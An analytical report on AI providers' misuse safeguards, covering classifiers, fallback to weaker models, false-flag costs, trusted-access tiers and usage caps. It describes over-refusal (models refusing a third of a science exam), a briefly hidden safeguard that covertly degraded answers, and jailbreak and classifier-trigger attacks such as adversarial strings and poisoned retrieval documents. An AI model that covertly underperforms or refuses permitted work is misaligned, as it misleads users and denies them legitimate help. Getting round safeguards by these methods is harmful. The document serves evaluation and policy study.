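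Testers could also evade it. OpenAI's own testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six complete ones and 14 partial ones. The UK AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours, which succeeded on 77.8 per cent of a test set when allowed up to 200 tries at each request. Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty found none in a similar number of hours, but OpenAI's testers were attacking a single layer of its defences, so the comparison is weak evidence of which company's full system was stronger.

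The evidence conflicts on whether GPT-5.2 lacked the dangerous ability. OpenAI tested its models on 15 simulated attacks on computer networks. A model passed a scenario if at least one of its 16 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80 per cent of the scenarios, and GPT-5.2 Thinking, the reasoning version of the fallback model, passed 47 per cent. But the 47 per cent figure includes four scenarios for which OpenAI gives no GPT-5.2 Thinking result, and counts them as failures. Of the other 11, GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten and GPT-5.2 Thinking passed seven.

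*Model Evaluation*, by the security company Irregular, describes GPT-5.3-Codex as "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 in offensive skill. The table gives the average success rates from Irregular's tests, as OpenAI reports them.

| Type of task | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks on simulated networks | 86% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 80% |
| Avoiding detection | 53% | 53% |

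Irregular ran the two models with different agent software, which may explain why the older one did better. Its tasks were also shorter than OpenAI's simulated attacks, so the newer model's advantage may lie in longer operations. An attacker sent to GPT-5.2 probably lost little on a single well-defined step, such as exploiting a known kind of flaw.

GPT-5.2 did better on the second condition. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored slightly higher than GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's tests of how well each model followed the company's cybersecurity rules. Any reduction in risk from rerouting may therefore have come as much from the older model's refusals as from any lack of skill.

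### OpenAI's later models

OpenAI's later models rely more on delaying or blocking answers. With GPT-5.6, in June 2026, a risky request triggered an extra safety check that could delay or withhold the answer. If an account made many risky requests, OpenAI could temporarily apply the check to everything it sent to the larger GPT-5.6 models. A user who didn't want to wait could retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that skipped the extra check. Users had to switch models themselves. A later version of OpenAI's help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer offers the retry.

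GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is the first model that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, one level above "High". According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some of the model's classifiers monitor patterns in its internal activity. If they detect signs that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text while a second check determines whether to block it. The pause prevents a partial answer from the strong model from reaching a weaker one.

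For accounts that look risky, OpenAI keeps the same model but makes it more cautious. It trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary, under which the model refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity requests it would normally answer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that after suspicious activity, API customers can also get an error and lose access to the model for up to seven days. If a developer labels each end user's requests with an identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the user responsible. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation.

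A model's settings can greatly change what it will do. In tests of writing code to demonstrate a vulnerability, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks with standard access and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's trusted access setting for defenders. A stricter setting also preserves the model's full quality for unrelated work, which a weaker model can't do. But a jailbreak that defeats the setting gives an attacker access to everything Astra can do, which is more than they would get by jailbreaking a weaker model.

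OpenAI therefore depends heavily on Astra's resistance to jailbreaks. Four private testing companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added defences against them.

OpenAI's figures also show that a smaller model from the same family can be a poor fallback. OpenAI tested Astra and two smaller GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, without the classifiers that normally protect them.

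| Jailbreak prompts refused | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Severe biological risks | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

Luna failed to refuse 27 per cent of the prompts on severe biological risks, 15 times Astra's rate of 1.8 per cent. If the classifiers missed the same share of attacks on both models, Luna would be the safer choice only if its answers did less than a fifteenth as much harm on average as Astra's. In cybersecurity, Luna failed about 1.5 times as often as Astra, so a much smaller gap in ability would be enough to make Luna safer.

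## What do these defences cost legitimate users?

### Why most flags are mistakes

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier flags far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest will flag 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Only about 2 per cent of its flags will be correct.

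Catching every harmful request would hardly change the share of flags that are correct. Reducing false positives would help much more, but half the flags would be correct only if the classifier wrongly flagged about one harmless request in 10,000, a fiftieth of the rate in this example.

If each flagged request had a 2 per cent chance of being harmful and came from a different account, a provider that closed accounts after a single flag would close about 50 honest accounts for every abusive one. With a fallback, the same honest users would get a somewhat weaker answer to one question. Under the earlier assumptions about the drawbacks of a weaker model, a fallback makes sense once the chance of harm exceeds 0.11 per cent. A 2 per cent chance is well above that threshold, though it is a poor reason for a ban.

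False flags also affect some users more than others. Suppose that virologists and security engineers send 1 per cent of the million requests and get half of the false flags. The classifier then flags a quarter of their harmless requests, and about one in 400 of everybody else's. These specialists might give up on the model, even though most customers would barely notice the safeguard.

### How often Fable 5 falls back

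Anthropic reported at launch that Claude Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, a figure that includes correct flags as well as mistakes. A session can contain many requests. If each of ten requests independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag is 1 - 0.995^10, or 4.9 per cent, so a classifier like the one in the example could produce a figure close to Anthropic's.

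The overall fallback rate is also a poor measure of the effect on biologists, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. If 3 per cent of sessions involved biology and all of them fell back, along with 1 per cent of other sessions, the overall rate would still be just under 4 per cent.

Anthropic knew that this would frustrate biologists. It argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many customers who never ask about biology. As an example of why precision is difficult, it gives the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash.

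On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules that define what the classifier should block, described harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The change mainly helps students, clinicians and people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means.

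Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, as Anthropic acknowledges. The update therefore helped researchers in these fields least, although they had the most to gain from a stronger model. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but gave no figure for how many the classifier misses.

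How much a fallback harms users depends on what they would otherwise have had. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the realistic alternative to Fable 5 was Opus all the time, not Fable 5 without safeguards, so people who lose Fable 5 for 5 per cent of their requests are still better off. This answers most complaints well, but it is less convincing for biologists. At launch they got Opus 4.8 for biology either way, and had to work out whether Fable 5, at twice the price per token, was worth choosing for anything else.

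Legitimate users lose less when the fallback model is better. On a coding benchmark from the software company Cursor, Opus 5 scored 70 per cent at $8.23 per task and Fable 5 scored 70.5 per cent at $17.32, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A programmer moved from Fable 5 to Opus 5 would therefore lose very little on tasks like these.

### Benchmark scores with and without the fallback

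When independent testers score a model like Fable 5, they can let the second model answer the requests Fable 5 refuses, which is roughly what a user with the fallback on would get. They can instead count every refusal as a failure, which shows how much of the work Fable 5 completed by itself.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, has used both methods. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a high rate of refusals, especially on biology and cybersecurity questions, and gives scores with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. The table's stricter scores for Fable 5 come from DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Those for its successor come from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which used both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks.

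| Benchmark | Model | With fallback | Fallbacks counted as failures |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index (overall score) | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Vals Index (overall score) | Fable 5.1 | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

The two GPQA Diamond scores differ by 37.6 percentage points. If they differ only in how they treat refusals, this gap is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, which means Fable 5 refused more than a third of an ordinary science exam. A chat app user might hardly have noticed, because Opus 4.8 is also good at such questions, but a developer who hadn't turned on the fallback would have received a refusal each time.

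The fallback worked less well on SRE Bench, where it was used on 195 of 262 tasks. Judging by the scores, Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (42 per cent), while only 32 of the 195 tasks with a fallback ended in a pass (16 per cent). Some of this gap may be because the flagged tasks were harder.

Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, recorded fallbacks on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Fable 5 fell back on 9 per cent. It still scored 53 per cent with the fallback, more than 7 points above the next-best model, Opus 4.8. Its gains on the other 91 per cent of questions far outweighed any loss from the fallbacks.

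*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is closer to everyday professional work. Its long computer tasks span 55 fields and come from projects that experts had already completed. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks. It passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it did alone and 17.6 per cent of those its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, for a combined pass rate of 22.0 per cent.

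These figures are slightly inconsistent, because diverting 35 per cent of the tasks would give a combined rate of about 21 per cent. But the diverted tasks were probably not much harder than the others, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8 per cent of the tasks that Fable 5 did alone and 24.0 per cent of all the tasks. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the change of model.

The safeguards became stricter for programmers after Fable 5 returned in July with a new cybersecurity classifier. According to *Fable 5 is back, here's what changed*, the model's score on Mercor's APEX-SWE software engineering benchmark fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8 per cent. The new classifier removed about half of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8, which scored 45.3 per cent. Scores on professional services tasks hardly changed.

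A refusal is more disruptive when it comes in the middle of a task. The bioinformatics company LatchBio found in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* that on most of its benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. By then, the model had typically run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. At $50 per million, those tokens cost less than ten cents. Losing the unfinished analysis is the bigger problem, and LatchBio recommends switching on a fallback to prevent it.

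### The hidden safeguards of June 2026

Users can take a fallback into account only if they know about it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with one safeguard hidden from the people it affected. The safeguard covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's safety tests. According to the card, Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers to these requests less effective instead of handing the requests over to another model. It would do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote, or using a version with slight extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than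 0.1 per cent of organisations.

AI researchers and policy experts objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its own best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

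Giving deliberately weak code also creates a practical problem, because a researcher who asked for help with a training program may blame the idea being tested instead of the code. Someone who receives a refusal, or a notice that Opus 4.8 answered, at least knows to look for help elsewhere.

Anthropic backed down the next day, apologised and told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Users would now see when a flagged request fell back to Opus 4.8, and API developers would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, records the change.

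Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden safeguard, it said, can target a narrower set of requests, with very few false positives (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*).

Mowshowitz explains that each visible switch to a fallback shows attackers that their latest wording triggered the classifier, which makes it much easier to find wording that doesn't. Boundary Point Jailbreaking needed only this information. To compensate, the provider has to block more harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

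But Mowshowitz concludes that hiding the safeguard was worse. A hidden safeguard that affects 0.03 per cent of requests can make far more people suspicious than it affects, because anyone who gets a strange answer about machine learning may wonder whether it was deliberate. He would prefer a visible safeguard that triggers ten times as often, since the people affected still get an answer from Opus 4.8. His figures are only illustrative, but even at that higher rate the safeguard would affect just 3,000 requests in a million.

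Hiding a safeguard also gives only limited protection. An attacker can test for it by sending the same problem in several wordings and comparing the quality of the answers, or by comparing them with another model's. This takes more requests than reading a notice, but a well-funded competitor can afford them. Honest users are less likely to run such tests, so they are more likely to be misled.

Whether Anthropic should restrict this work at all is still an open question, even though the safeguard is now visible. In its system card, Anthropic expresses concern about speeding up other developers who may not have comparable safeguards. It also told Fortune that it wanted to protect the US and allied lead in chips and the software that runs them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). But the restriction also protects Anthropic's business, and Anthropic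 decides which of its competitors' requests to restrict.

### The burden of usage caps

A rate limit can delay or prevent an answer, but it doesn't make the answer worse. A one-minute delay is a nuisance for someone chatting, but an AI agent that reaches its limit halfway through rewriting a program may leave the program unable to run.

Spending limits restrict new and small customers most, because providers raise the limits as customers spend more. Artificial Analysis spent about $2,200 running Humanity's Last Exam on Fable 5. A university group on Anthropic's Start tier, which caps spending at $500 a month, would need five months to repeat the test unless it obtained a higher limit. A company on the Scale tier could run it 90 times in a month.

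These defences also hinder safety researchers, because their work looks like an attack. Repeating the largest Best-of-N jailbreaking tests might mean sending 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times each, or 1.59 million requests in all. At 500 input tokens per request and Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, the input alone could cost $7,950, or 16 months of spending at the Start tier's cap. A provider that closes accounts after repeated flags would probably end the study on its first day. The UK AI Security Institute's researchers had accounts exempt from bans, but an unknown graduate student can't count on getting one.

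Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that some researchers feared suspension or legal action for testing models in good faith. They proposed that companies promise not to punish such work if it followed the usual rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. They also criticised access programmes in which the company picks the researchers, because the company might favour those unlikely to embarrass it.

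Users often can't tell why a cap exists. When Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers in July 2025, it cited heavy demand, people who ran Claude around the clock, and others who shared or resold their accounts. The first two are problems of capacity and price, while sharing and reselling break the company's rules. The same limit addressed all of them, so a subscriber who reached it couldn't tell which problem it was meant to solve.

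The launch of Fable 5 added to the confusion. Anthropic included the model in its subscriptions until 22 June, and planned to charge extra for it from 23 June until the company had enough capacity. According to Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 also used up a subscriber's allowance twice as fast as Opus. A subscriber could therefore end up using Opus because of a safety classifier, to make an allowance last, or because Fable 5 was no longer included. The first calls for rewording the request, the second for waiting, and the third for paying more.

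Providers could reduce this confusion by giving the reason each time they limit a user. For limits on capacity and spending, this has almost no downside. For a safety limit, a precise reason also helps an attacker, so a provider may prefer to say only that the limit concerns safety and offer a way to appeal.

### Attacks that trigger safeguards on purpose

Attackers can also exploit false positives to block legitimate users. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Qingzhao Zhang, Ziyang Xiong and Z. Morley Mao showed that a short, harmless-looking text can make a classifier flag almost any request that contains it. An attacker who has tampered with a victim's software can add the text to every request without the victim seeing it. In the researchers' tests, about 30 characters of such text made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97 per cent of requests.

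*Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes an attack that, unlike the previous one, doesn't require any access to the victim's software. Many chatbots search a collection of documents before answering. If an attacker can add a document that seems dangerous, the chatbot may retrieve it along with the useful ones and refuse an ordinary question.

Something similar can happen without an attacker. LatchBio found that in 40 per cent of refusals partway through an analysis, the model had opened a file in a format commonly used for data on individual cells. The company suspects that the model was reading the raw data shortly before it refused. If so, the contents of a file can stop a task even when the user's request was acceptable.

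The damage depends on what the provider does with a flag. If the provider refuses flagged requests, the attacker can shut down the victim's service. If it sends them to a weaker model, the service keeps running at lower quality, unless that model also refuses. If it closes accounts after a certain number of flags, the attacker can get an honest customer banned. This is another reason for a person to review an account before it is closed, particularly if the flags began suddenly and all the requests contain the same unusual text.

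### Trusted access

Trusted access is meant to give specialists the answers that general safeguards withhold. In the first example in this section, specialists sent 10,000 requests and received 2,500 of the 5,000 false flags. If the provider could verify all the specialists and exempt their requests, false flags would halve. The share of flags that were correct would rise from 2 to nearly 4 per cent, as long as none of the specialists was an attacker.

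When OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, it acknowledged that restrictions had caused friction for people working in good faith. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the programme had three levels of access by May.

| Access | Who it is for | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | General work, with standard safeguards |
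| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Vetted defenders | Most defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a repair works |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, including defenders of critical infrastructure | Authorised attacks on systems to test their defences |

OpenAI illustrates the difference with a published software flaw. Standard GPT-5.5 declined to write a program demonstrating the flaw and offered defensive help. With trusted access, it wrote the program but wouldn't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote software for attacking the live website and tested it successfully on a local practice server. OpenAI still blocks users with trusted access from activities such as stealing passwords, deploying malware and breaking into other people's systems.

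Verification alone doesn't guarantee a useful answer. In August OpenAI expanded its programme for defenders, now called Daybreak, and divided it into two tiers. The Blue tier offered general models without the usual cybersecurity classifiers, and the Red tier offered models trained for security work. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of requests for advanced offensive work with standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent in the Blue tier, compared with 95.0 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber in the Red tier. Removing the classifiers made almost no difference, presumably because Sol's own training still led it to refuse. Many defenders don't need help with such requests, but those who do gained little from the Blue tier at that point.

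Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. When Anthropic first announced plans for trusted access in biology, it intended to start with a small number of researchers from a range of organisations, removing the biology and chemistry safeguards for them but keeping the cybersecurity ones. This restriction is sensible because credentials in biology are not evidence that someone needs help with hacking.

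Applicants give up some privacy in return. Daybreak requires identity verification, monitoring, restrictions on approved uses and legal attestations. Since 1 September 2026, every individual account has also needed a hardware security key, a small device needed to log in. The key protects against thieves, for whom a trusted account is worth much more than an ordinary one. Closer monitoring by OpenAI could also make it harder for a security consultant to keep any promise to clients not to tell anyone about their security weaknesses.

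Trusted access is also easier to get for people whose work fits a recognised category. A hospital laboratory can readily show what it does, but a student, a retired chemist or an amateur who looks for software flaws may have an equally good reason for asking and no employer to confirm it. Providers also tend to start with large organisations. The Next Web reports that Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks can now build OpenAI's security models into their products and services. Smaller competitors may have to wait or buy from these companies.

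A provider could make access fairer by accepting other evidence, such as a record of responsibly reported flaws or a reference from a verified researcher. It could also publish how many applicants it rejects and let them appeal. But looser criteria would admit more attackers, who would get answers that the ordinary safeguards block. Granting access in stages limits the damage. For example, a newcomer could begin with help analysing malware and get help with attacks on live systems only after proving that they have the owner's permission.
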